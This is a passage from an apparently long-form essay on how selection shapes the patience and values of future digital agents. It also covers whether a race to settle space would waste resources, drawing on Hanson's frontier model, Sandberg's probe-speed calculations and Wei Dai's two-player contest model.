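The theorem's conclusion depends on its assumptions. It treats time as continuous. In versions where households decide once per period, economists have found examples in which wealth keeps moving in cycles, including one where even the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin, 2025) adds a steady inflow of new agents who start with no wealth. Depending on conditions, either the most patient agents own everything or some less patient ones keep part of the capital. A government can move the economy from the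 first outcome to the second by issuing public debt, taxing wages or subsidizing capital.

### Accurate beliefs and sensible risks

Patience alone does not decide who survives in markets where people bet on uncertain events. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, show that when markets allocate resources efficiently, survival depends entirely on discount factors and beliefs. In their later survey, which assumes that total resources stay within fixed bounds, each trader has a survival index

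log β − I

where I measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the true probabilities. Any trader whose index is below the highest one in the market eventually vanishes. Suppose that a trader bets every year on a fair coin and thinks heads has a 60 percent chance. I is then about 0.02, so this mistake costs the trader as much as discounting the future by an extra 2 percent a year.

In a growing economy, selection favors agents whose satisfaction keeps rising with consumption, as well as patient ones. People who expect to be much richer later may see little point in saving if extra consumption soon stops adding much to their satisfaction. At a constant 2 percent growth, differences in this trait can matter far more than a difference of 0.1 percentage points in the annual discount rate. But Blume and Easley's formula for growing economies implies that the effect of this trait depends on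 how much total consumption has grown, while the effect of patience depends on how much time has passed. Under cubic growth, the trait's effect increases only with the logarithm of time, so patience eventually matters more.

Selection may take a very long time. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) finds that markets eliminate investors with wrong beliefs if everyone has the same preferences, but that with realistic numbers the process is "excessively slow". If preferences differ even slightly, investors with badly mistaken beliefs can come to dominate. Imperfect markets can also reward mistakes. For example, over-optimists may bid up asset prices so far that better-informed investors sensibly save less, and so lose out to the optimists.

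Selection also acts on attitudes to risk. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, summarize their 1992 result on which investment rules survive. The trader whose share of wealth grows fastest on average ends up with all the wealth. A trader achieves this growth by saving at the highest rate and spreading bets according to the true probabilities. Rational investors with other preferences can lose everything to people who follow this rule for no good reason.

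In a simple repeated bet, the winning approach is the Kelly rule, which maximizes the average growth rate of wealth. The earlier gamble had a 60 percent chance of doubling the stake and a 40 percent chance of losing it. An agent that values every unit of resources equally stakes everything each time, so it has a 0.6 percent chance of still owning anything after ten rounds. An agent following the Kelly rule stakes a fifth of its wealth each time, and its wealth grows by about 2 percent a round in the long run. So selection favors reckless agents less than their expected gains suggest.

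Copying can change this result. Suppose the winner of each bet splits its doubled wealth with a new copy, and every copy bets on a separate event. A large lineage then grows by about 20 percent a round, because luck averages out across its members. Selection among copying lineages should therefore favor boldness toward risks that affect each copy separately and caution toward risks that affect all copies at once. Shared risks made dividing the copies worthwhile in Brennan, Lo and Zhao's model.

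A lineage's reserves also affect its chances of survival. Blume and Easley describe a model by the economists Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which a firm tries to maximize the expected value of the dividends it pays its owners. Such a firm never holds more than a certain amount in reserve, so a long enough run of losses will eventually bankrupt it. Other firms pay out less and have some chance of surviving forever. A lineage that spent everything above a fixed reserve on art or charity would face the same risk as the first firm, because some of that apparent surplus is insurance against later losses.

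### Displacement on fixed resources

Now suppose that a territory has room for two million digital agents, half of them music lovers and half plain copiers. Whenever an agent stops running, another takes its place, and the plain copiers multiply 1 percent a year faster than the music lovers. After a thousand years, the plain copiers outnumber the music lovers by about 22,000 to 1 (e<sup>0.01 × 1,000</sup> ≈ 22,000), and only about 90 music lovers remain.

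Growth in the territory does not change this ratio. If the territory expanded with the cube of time between year 1,000 and year 2,000, it would hold eight times as many agents, and about 730 music lovers would remain. If it grew by a steady 2 percent a year instead, their share would be just as small, but there would be 44 billion of them. Fast growth can thus hide displacement from the losers, who may prosper without noticing that they are becoming irrelevant.

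Secure property prevents this. If the music lovers own half the places outright, the plain copiers can only crowd more copies into their own half, and after a thousand years each side still owns a million places. The copiers could buy more only if they saved enough and the music lovers were willing to sell.

Even slightly insecure property reopens the channel. An owner who loses one part in ten thousand of its wealth to rivals each year falls behind as quickly as one who spends that much, so the last column of the table applies to both. In year 100, saving everything instead of nine-tenths is worth about 0.3 percent a year. By year 3,000 it is worth only 0.01 percent, no more than the losses to rivals, and by year one million it is worth 0.00003 percent. As growth slows, property therefore has to become more secure for differences in saving to matter more than losses to rivals.

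Shulman recognized that insecurity also weakens the case for patience. An owner with a 1 percent chance each year of losing everything has about a 37 percent chance of keeping its savings for a century and almost no chance of keeping them for a thousand years. Selection then favors owners who put their savings into weapons.

### A Malthusian model of patience

*Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (Hansson and Stuart, 1990) models natural selection on preferences in a population whose size adjusts to its resources. In equilibrium, the population is as large as the environment can sustain, and every agent has the preferences that maximize its biological fitness. Selection is much more complete here than through the saving channel in my example above, where the 99 percent saver kept most of its position.

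The winners in this model follow the golden rule of saving, rather than simply saving the most. The rule keeps consumption per head at its highest sustainable level. If they saved more, they would have so much capital to maintain that they would have less to live on. They also give later generations the same weight as their own.

Slower growth makes the selected agents more patient. Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, explains that the discount rate in this model should match the population's long-run growth rate. In a growing population, a descendant born later is a smaller share of the total than one born today, so later births count for less in selection. Using European population growth since 1500, Hansson and Stuart estimated a discount rate between zero and a few percent a year. If the population instead followed resources that grew with the cube of time (t), the same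 logic would give a discount rate of 3/t, which falls toward zero. This extrapolation suggests that cubic growth would favor more patience than any human has.

Collins notes that people in rich Western countries save well below the golden rule level that the model predicts, while some Asian countries come closer to it or may exceed it. Selection may not have had enough time, or the model may leave out something important, such as risks that affect a whole population at once. Hansson and Stuart also suggest that harsh environments select for people who work and save more, which might explain why societies with cold winters escaped Malthusian conditions first. Collins finds this explanation hard to reconcile with the dense populations that later lived in those regions.

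Copying might favor patience more than human reproduction does. A human child carries only half of each parent's genes, while a digital copy can carry all of the original's values. In *Evolved Preferences* (1997), Hanson therefore expected the longer time horizon of asexual reproduction to prevail. He predicted "a future of very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians", meaning agents who copy themselves and update their beliefs correctly. His prediction about risk is less secure than the one about patience, because copies that face separate risks can gamble with less danger of all losing at once.

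### Time for a trait to spread

Slower technological change could strengthen selection even if slower economic growth did not. Assadi points out that rapid change keeps altering which practices are advantageous, so no practice has time to displace all the others. With a steady advantage of 1 percent a year, a trait needs about 920 years to go from 1 percent of a population to 99 percent. Over the past 920 years, the advantage has shifted from farming and mounted warfare to manufacturing and software. With an advantage of 0.01 percent, the trait would need about 92,000 years, more than seven times as long as people have farmed.

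If a mature civilization had discovered nearly everything useful, the same traits could stay advantageous for millions of years. Even very small advantages would then be enough to transform it, provided that displacement was still possible. But if property were secure and owners spent only out of their returns, selection would have very little to act on, even over a long stable period.

### Which values would win

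Trammell and Patel predict that, if property stays secure, the earth will go to those who start out richest, save the most, invest roughly as the Kelly rule recommends, and can commit themselves and their heirs to continuing. These likely winners are not especially ruthless. Commitment matters because an heir who splurged would have no wages to start again with and could almost never recover. Family trusts already restrict what heirs can spend, and AI agents may be much easier to bind to a plan.

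In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists the assumptions behind this forecast, including that everyone respects property claims indefinitely, however large they become, and that humans continue to hold most of the capital. One reader of Trammell and Patel's essay rejected the second of these, arguing that rapid change would create new forms of capital, that AIs would understand these much better than people would, and that the human share would fall to roughly zero. This could happen without theft, since a market can move wealth from those who know less to those who know more.

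Governments could change the result, though not always as they intended. Trammell and Patel say that if governments capped inequality, selection might favor people with the most children instead of those with the most savings. That change could be very fast among digital agents, since an agent that copied itself would collect another dividend for each copy if dividends were equal.

A minimum rate of spending would restrain savers more directly. American foundations generally have to spend 5 percent of their assets a year. Trammell and Patel think this rule would have little effect if capital earned many times that much. Under cubic growth, however, the requirement would become severe. If returns fell to 0.3 percent, a foundation spending 5 percent a year would lose half its wealth in about fifteen years. To slow savers down without using up their wealth, the required rate would have to fall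 along with returns.

Taxes on natural resources would become more useful near physical limits. Owners of raw materials and undeveloped land now receive only about 5 percent of income, so such taxes can't raise much. Trammell and Patel expect that share to approach 100 percent as solar panels and robot factories fill the available space. Taxing resources that people have already claimed would not reduce their supply, and owners could not avoid the tax by moving a star somewhere with lower rates.

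If property is insecure, selection favors agents that are good at copying themselves, taking territory and holding it. Patience can still help them do this. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models colonists in a region where nobody can enforce rights to unclaimed star systems. After long selection, the remaining colonists are infinitely patient about investments that keep up with the moving frontier, and the return they want from those investments is more colonies.

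As the strategy-stealing argument implies, saving serves many final goals equally well, so selection for saving would not favor an agent that wants music over one that wants paperclips. Which goals became common would depend heavily on who was rich and patient at the start. An agent that valued saving for its own sake would also do well, and its rivals might not recognize it until they began spending and it did not.

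Saving helps an agent achieve a further goal only if it eventually spends what it saved. A frontier moving at light speed would reach 90 percent of the galaxies within its range in about 60 billion years, after which waiting could add at most a ninth to what had already been collected. With secure property, a lineage could start spending much earlier. If it spent 1 percent of its returns from the beginning, it would still finish with about 60 percent as much wealth as a lineage that had spent nothing.

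## Would a race for new territory use up what it claims?

Secure ownership lets a lineage save and spend at its own pace, but nobody owns a star system that no probe has reached. If the system goes to whoever arrives first, everyone has a reason to hurry, and settlers may turn much of what they claim into fuel for claiming more. Shulman wrote in a 2012 post that a good purpose adds almost nothing to a probe's weight, so agents with good values can keep up. But to do so, they may have to burn as much as their rivals.

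A commons is a resource that anyone may take, such as fish in the open sea. Users tend to take too much of it, because any fish one boat leaves, another will catch. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* applies this idea to the stars.

### How Hanson's frontier works

Hanson treats settlement as a repeating cycle. Space is nearly empty apart from scattered "oases", such as stars. A "seed", meaning a probe that can build a colony, lands at an oasis. The colony grows for s years and then launches new seeds, which fly a distance x at speed v. The whole cycle takes

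T = s + δ + x/v

where δ is the time a seed needs to stop at its new oasis. The lineage as a whole advances at speed x/T, which is slower than its seeds fly.

A colony with resources R can launch N = (R − F)/C seeds, where F is the resources needed for the launching equipment and C is the resources needed for each seed. Dust, cosmic rays and breakdowns destroy most of the seeds on the way. If a colony must launch A seeds for one to survive on average, it has G = N/A surviving successors. Hanson assumes that the first seed to land keeps the oasis, because he finds it hard to see how anyone could enforce property rights in empty systems against seeds moving at a large fraction of the speed of light.

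Suppose that oases are ten light-years apart, seeds fly at half the speed of light, one seed in a thousand survives, and colonies double their resources every ten years. One lineage waits 100 years before launching, by which time each colony can build 4,000 seeds, so four survive to found new colonies. A second lineage launches after 80 years, when each colony has a quarter of the resources, so only one seed survives. The number of new colonies therefore quadruples each generation in the first lineage but stays constant in the second. If stopping takes no time, however, the second lineage completes a cycle in 100 years instead of 120. After 10,000 years it is 1,000 light-years from home, while the first has gone only 833.

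In Hanson's model, the colonists at the front have the highest x/T that keeps G, the average number of surviving successors per colony, from falling below 1. Their G is exactly 1, because if it were higher, some colonists could leave a little sooner or fly a little further and pull ahead of the rest. A lineage that launched earlier than those at the front would average less than one survivor per colony and die out. Enormous growth at each oasis therefore goes together with enormous losses between oases.

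This leaves no room for surplus values at the front. If the hasty colonists spent a tenth of their resources on music before launching, they would need about a year and a half to grow back to 1,000 seeds. After 10,000 years, the delays would put them 15 light-years behind, more than a full hop. If they instead launched on time with 900 seeds, their numbers would shrink by a tenth in each generation.

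Selection at the front also favors tough seeds. Hanson calculates that a trillion plain seeds are worth as much as a million seeds that can penetrate twice as far, or a thousand that can penetrate four times as far. This follows if the risk per light-year is constant. If one plain seed in a trillion survives a trip, halving the risk per light-year raises survival to one in a million, and halving it again raises it to about one in a thousand.

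In two versions of the model, colonists do best to wait until growth at their oasis has slowed before launching. Hanson infers that people with these preferences would stay in the solar system until economic growth began to slow. The race would then begin at about the time physical limits were ending fast growth at home.

### What the colonists leave behind

Random setbacks make most colonists fall behind the front. In the 1998 model, each later generation of these colonists stays longer at its oases and becomes more numerous. As good oases fill up, seeds try to land at poorer ones.

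Hanson, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), describes how such colonists might live a million years from now. He sees at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants. Colonists at the front "devote few resources to luxuries" and do not care what state they leave an oasis in. Those who fall somewhat behind would rather gamble on going either much faster or much slower than keep a medium speed, since only great luck can bring them back to the front. They also devote more resources to scouting, maneuvering and fighting over newly settled oases, which slows them further.

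Hanson thinks these colonists can still find happiness and nobility. He also allows that other descendants, settled well behind the frontier, might build mansions or shape gas clouds into sculptures. Selection at the frontier determines who leads the expansion, but most of the settled volume eventually lies far behind it, and how much the pioneers used up matters to the people who live there.

Hanson's 1998 paper, written partly to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens, predicts that a long-settled region could contain large amounts of unused resources. Colonists would take whatever supports rapid growth and ignore anything that takes a long time to extract. They would leave garbage where the best oases used to be, but many poorer ones might remain untouched. The 2008 chapter assumes that launching seeds destroys resources, or at least makes them useless for other purposes for a long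 time. Neither work estimates what fraction of resources would be lost.

The fraction of all usable resources that a race would destroy is roughly the share located in systems settlers use as launch sites, multiplied by the share of those systems' resources that they burn. If settlers launch from every system and burn 90 percent of its usable resources, the race destroys 90 percent of all usable resources. If they launch from only one star in a galaxy of a hundred billion, burning all of that star's resources destroys about one part in a hundred billion of the total.

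### Reaching distant stars in one or two hops

The low figure is close to what Sandberg had in mind when he and Stuart Armstrong outlined a plan for intergalactic settlement in 2013. In their plan, a civilization uses a small part of one solar system to send a self-copying probe directly to every galaxy within reach. Each probe copies itself on arrival, and the copies settle that galaxy's stars. Sandberg says they intended to show that settlement on this scale is physically possible and did not try to maximize its speed.

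Selection has little chance to change settlers who fly directly to distant stars. Settlers who advance ten light-years at a time need some 6,000 generations to travel 60,000 light-years across the Milky Way, and at each stop, colonists with slightly different habits can become more or less common. Under the direct plan, a distant star is two generations from home, so its settlers have had almost no opportunity to evolve into Hanson's frontier colonists. The people at the first launch decide what kind of settlers arrive. Those people might still be competing with each other, however, and Sandberg warns that competition could change the strategy.

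The launch itself would use relatively little mass, at least with perfect technology. Suppose each probe delivers 500 tons, the heaviest payload Sandberg mentions, and flies at 96 percent of the speed of light. Fuel for stopping makes the probe about seven times as heavy as its payload. If engineers could convert mass completely into energy, sending one probe to each of a hundred billion stars in the Milky Way would use less than a trillionth of the Sun's mass. Sending one to each of 10<sup>22</sup> stars in the reachable universe would use about 7 percent of it. If the payload weighed only 30 grams, even the larger program would need just a ninth of the Moon's mass.

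Braking is a serious obstacle without perfect engines. By Sandberg's rocket formula, a probe with a fusion engine must weigh about 100 times its payload to stop from half the speed of light, and about 17 million times its payload to stop from 96 percent. Probes might instead brake against magnetic fields, and on the longest trips the expansion of space slows them without fuel.

Hanson's 2008 scenario rules out the direct plan because it assumes that nobody can make a seed that reliably and rapidly crosses a million light-years in one voyage. Seeds fail more often the further they fly, so his colonists travel fastest by stopping often. If this is true, most systems on the way could become launch sites. Hanson and Sandberg reach different conclusions largely because they disagree about how far a single probe can go.

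A probe might also gather fuel without stopping. One writer on intergalactic settlement imagined societies living aboard fast probes, collecting matter along the way, multiplying in flight and looking for ways to go faster. They would have to bring everything they collected up to the probe's speed before using it, and their exhaust would fly off backward, making it hard for later travelers to use. Such a race could waste most of the resources in its path. But reaching 99.9 percent of the speed of light takes 3.5 times as much energy as reaching 99 percent, and it shortens the trip by less than 1 percent. A probe that turned aside to collect the extra fuel could easily lose more time than it gained.

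### What extra energy buys

Sandberg derives the tradeoff between speed and numbers in *Space races*. A group has a mass R to spend on a launch. It makes a fraction f of this into probes and converts the rest into energy to accelerate them. The probes have total mass fR, and accelerating them takes (γ − 1)fRc<sup>2</sup>, where γ is the factor by which a moving object's total energy exceeds its energy at rest. The available energy is (1 − f)Rc<sup>2</sup>. Setting the two equal gives γ = 1/f, and therefore a speed of

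v = c√(1 − f<sup>2</sup>)

The table applies this formula to a trip of 100,000 light-years.

| Share of launch mass burned | Speed (share of light speed) | Arrival after a light signal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43.6% | 129,000 years |
| 50% | 86.6% | 15,500 years |
| 90% | 99.5% | 500 years |
| 99% | 99.995% | 5 years |
| 99.9% | 99.99995% | 18 days |

Burning 90 percent of its resources instead of 50 percent saves a group 15,000 years. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent saves less than five years and leaves the group with only a tenth as many probes. A civilization that only wants to settle the galaxy therefore has no reason to go that far.

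Diminishing returns do not automatically end a race for speed, though. Arriving eighteen days after the light signal instead of five years after it may decide who owns the star. Small differences in speed matter more on longer trips. Over a billion light-years, a probe that is faster by one part in a billion arrives a year earlier.

A better reason for optimism is that the mass set aside for launching, which the percentages in the table refer to, can be a tiny part of what a civilization owns. Sandberg calculates that even for γ = 10<sup>8</sup>, where collisions with the faint background radiation of the universe become a problem, settlers would have to harvest a sphere only 464 times as wide as the one they would need for γ = 2, containing a hundred million times as much mass. Even if the slower launch used up an entire solar system, the faster one would use up a hundred million of them,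 or one part in 10<sup>14</sup> of the stars in the reachable universe. He concludes that the resources used for speed are very small compared with the space it opens up.

### Why the richer group wins

Sandberg finds that if two groups launch from the same place at the same time, and each can see the other's actions, the one with more resources wins everything. It sends probes of the same mass as the poorer group's to the same destinations, and uses its extra resources to make them faster. The poorer group could send fewer, faster probes to a few targets, but the richer group could do the same, though it would have to give up some targets at first.

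The poorer group's best chance is to surprise its rival. In one of Sandberg's examples, it begins with a fifth of a solar system's resources and can reach a destination 200 light-years away in 361 years. Its rival has the other four-fifths and gets there in about 240. If the poorer group first settles nearby stars and uses their resources for a faster launch, it can arrive after 214 years. To win, it must gather resources for at least seven years but no more than about forty. Sandberg calls the rival's failure to claim those nearby stars a major strategic mistake.

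If the richer group is certain to win, the race might waste very little. The poorer group would have no reason to use up resources on a race it could not win, so the richer group would not need to use much to stay ahead. The risk of waste is greater when the groups are nearly equal in strength or when neither can tell which is stronger.

### The 2026 exchange

In the discussion of *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*, Wei Dai cited Hanson's paper as evidence that settling space resembles a tragedy of the commons. Greenblatt thought this possible but pretty unlikely. In his view, a civilization can send "an absurd number of probes" at nearly the maximum speed with a very small fraction of its resources, so using more would not win it more territory. He said he had not looked into the question seriously and might be completely wrong.

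Wei Dai answered with an AI-written argument that each further step toward light speed takes far more energy, so competitors would have to burn almost everything nearby. The energy rises without limit as a probe approaches light speed, but each additional nine, as in going from 0.999c to 0.9999c, multiplies it by only a little more than three. The argument also lacked a comparison between the total energy needed and the resources a civilization owns. Another participant objected that it wasn't nearly quantitative enough, and Wei Dai agreed that it was inconclusive.

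One participant, who had spent some time on the problem over the previous year, used to think Hanson was probably right and that uncoordinated settlers would waste most of a galaxy's resources. The participant now puts the chance at around 30 percent and points out that Hanson never estimated the fraction lost, which could be less than a millionth. The participant also thinks people know very little about the subject and have no strong arguments either way. The 30 percent is a judgment based on incomplete arguments rather than the result of a model of the race.

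### Wei Dai's two-player race

Wei Dai then proposed a small model. Players A and B each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second galaxy of the same size. A burns an amount c<sub>A</sub> of its holdings on the race and B burns c<sub>B</sub>. Each player's share of the new galaxy equals its share of the total effort, so A ends up with

(0.5 − c<sub>A</sub>) + c<sub>A</sub>/(c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>)

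A should keep increasing its effort until burning one more unit gains it just one unit of the new galaxy. That happens when c<sub>B</sub>/(c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>)<sup>2</sup> = 1. B faces the same problem, so in equilibrium each player burns 0.25, which is half of what it owns, and they split the new galaxy evenly. Each finishes with 0.75 of a galaxy, but would have had a whole one if they had agreed to split the new galaxy without racing.

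The result depends on how strongly effort affects who wins. In a standard contest model, a parameter r called decisiveness measures this, and A's share becomes

c<sub>A</sub><sup>r</sup>/(c<sub>A</sub><sup>r</sup> + c<sub>B</sub><sup>r</sup>)

Wei Dai's game has r = 1, so a player that makes twice its rival's effort gets two-thirds of the prize. With r = 0.1, it gets only about 52 percent. Each player's equilibrium effort is r/4 of the prize, so each uses up half of its holdings at r = 1, 5 percent at r = 0.1, and all of them at r = 2.

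With n equal players who together own the first galaxy, each burns r(n − 1)/n of its holdings. The table gives that share.

| Decisiveness | 2 players | 10 players | 100 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| r = 0.1 | 5% | 9% | 9.9% |
| r = 0.01 | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.99% |

More competitors make a decisive race much more wasteful, because each risks only a small share for a chance to take territory from the whole galaxy. An indecisive race wastes little however many compete. At r = 0.01, the loss stays below 1 percent even with a million competitors. Greenblatt claims that extra resources win hardly any extra territory, which would mean that r is close to zero.

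A single race from a small base into a huge territory can use up the base without wasting much overall. Suppose two players with half a galaxy each compete for ten new galaxies instead of one, with r = 1. Each would like to burn 2.5 galaxies but owns only half of one, so both burn everything they have. Together they lose one galaxy out of eleven, or 9 percent of the total. Repeated races are more dangerous because the settlers keep burning the territory they have just won to win the next.

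Wei Dai also suggested that territory might be worth more to a single owner than to several. A black hole could absorb the waste heat of computation, and its capacity to do so grows with the square of its mass. If a territory's value also grew with the square of its mass, half of it would be worth only a quarter as much as the whole. That would make a peaceful split less attractive, but it would also give rivals a reason to pool their mass and share the result, if they could trust each other.

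### More ships instead of faster ones

Suppose all competitors have the resources to fly at the highest speed their probes can survive. Putting more resources into speed then achieves nothing, so r is zero for speed. They may still be able to send more probes. Sandberg compares these extra probes to lottery tickets, sent in the hope that one arrives a little earlier or that a rival's probe breaks down.

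This lottery can be as decisive as Wei Dai's game. If random delays alone determine the order of arrival, and every probe has the same chance of arriving first, a group's chance of winning a star equals its share of the probes sent there, which is his formula with r = 1. Greenblatt may be right that an enormous number of probes takes few resources, but if both sides can send that many, each can gain by sending even more.

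However, luck decides the outcome only where neither side has a clear lead. Two civilizations whose homes are ten light-years apart might launch at the same moment at nearly the speed of light. In most directions, one of them would reach distant stars years before the other. If random delays are about a week, the order of arrival is uncertain for only about 0.2 percent of distant stars, those almost equally far from both homes. Sending extra ships wouldn't change who reaches the rest first. If delays are much longer than ten years, or if both groups start from the same solar system, either side could reach nearly any distant star first.

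Dust also limits how much it helps to launch more probes. If it destroys half of all probes every thousand light-years, a group must launch about a thousand to get one across 10,000 light-years, and about 10<sup>30</sup> to get one across 100,000 light-years. Fin Moorhouse, a researcher at Forethought, concludes that sending spare probes quickly stops working as debris increases, whereas shielding probably helps a lot.

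Sandberg's rough formula for dust supports this. A 30-gram probe as strong as diamond could survive hitting a 2.5-microgram dust grain only at speeds up to about 13 percent of the speed of light. A one-ton probe could survive it at more than 99.999 percent. The formula optimistically assumes that the probe's whole mass absorbs the impact, but it shows why building heavier probes may work where sending more light ones does not. Heavier probes take more resources, so competitors could also end up putting resources into shielding, until their probes could survive almost any grain on the route.

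Wei Dai's suggestion that competitors might add warships to escort their colony ships is harder to dismiss. Hanson assumed in a 2008 chapter that even a moderately developed colony needs few resources to defend itself, but a probe that has just landed has no factories yet. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that settlers would need about forty years to put a new system's resources to use. If two civilizations ten light-years apart launch probes at the same time and at almost the speed of light, the probes will reach any given star within about ten years of each other, so the second fleet would often arrive before the first had finished its defenses.

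Larger fleets could win many such battles, so r could be high even for stars where one side arrives years earlier. This seems the most plausible way for a race to become very wasteful among civilizations that can already fly as fast as physics and dust allow. Nobody has modeled it in detail.

### How fast settlers can use up a star

The waste also depends on how quickly colonists can get energy out of a star. Suppose they surround a Sun-like star with solar collectors and use its entire output for a thousand years to launch probes. That is about a ten-millionth of the light the star gives off during its life, and all that light is a small part of the energy in its mass. With perfect equipment, it would still be enough to send fifteen probes to every star in the Milky Way at 99.5 percent of the speed of light, each with a 500-ton payload and fuel for stopping. If colonists can collect energy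 only in this way, a race at the frontier uses very little of the energy in the systems it passes through, however fiercely they compete. They might use up a much larger share of the planets and asteroids, since they need building material.

Wei Dai replied that settlers might not have to wait for starlight. Small black holes rapidly give off energy as Hawking radiation, so a machine that fed matter into one might convert a whole star into usable energy. Nobody knows how to build such a machine or how fast it could run. If it could do this within a few centuries, settlers could use up most of a star before moving on, and Hanson's cutoff for resources that take too long to extract would leave far less untouched.

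Fast harvesting would matter most if probes could not fly all the way to their final destinations. One participant argued that by the time colonists in the middle landed and collected significant energy, the frontier would be far ahead of them. Wei Dai answered that direct settlement might be impractical beyond perhaps ten times the average distance between neighboring galaxies. With galaxies about ten million light-years apart, each hop could then cover 100 million light-years. Reaching the edge of the reachable universe would take about 165 hops, and every newly settled galaxy would have new targets within range.

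Each galaxy would have roughly 4,000 others within that distance. A coordinated civilization could therefore launch from a few galaxies and leave the rest intact. Without coordination, the settlers of each galaxy might burn part of their own galaxy to compete for the same targets.

Settlers could lose a great deal even if they used few resources on travel. Sandberg says that using resources too early, rather than waiting for the universe to cool, can lose a factor of 10<sup>30</sup>. He finds that large-scale settlement need not waste significant resources on travel, but warns that bad ground rules, or none, could lead to major waste once settlers are too far apart to coordinate.
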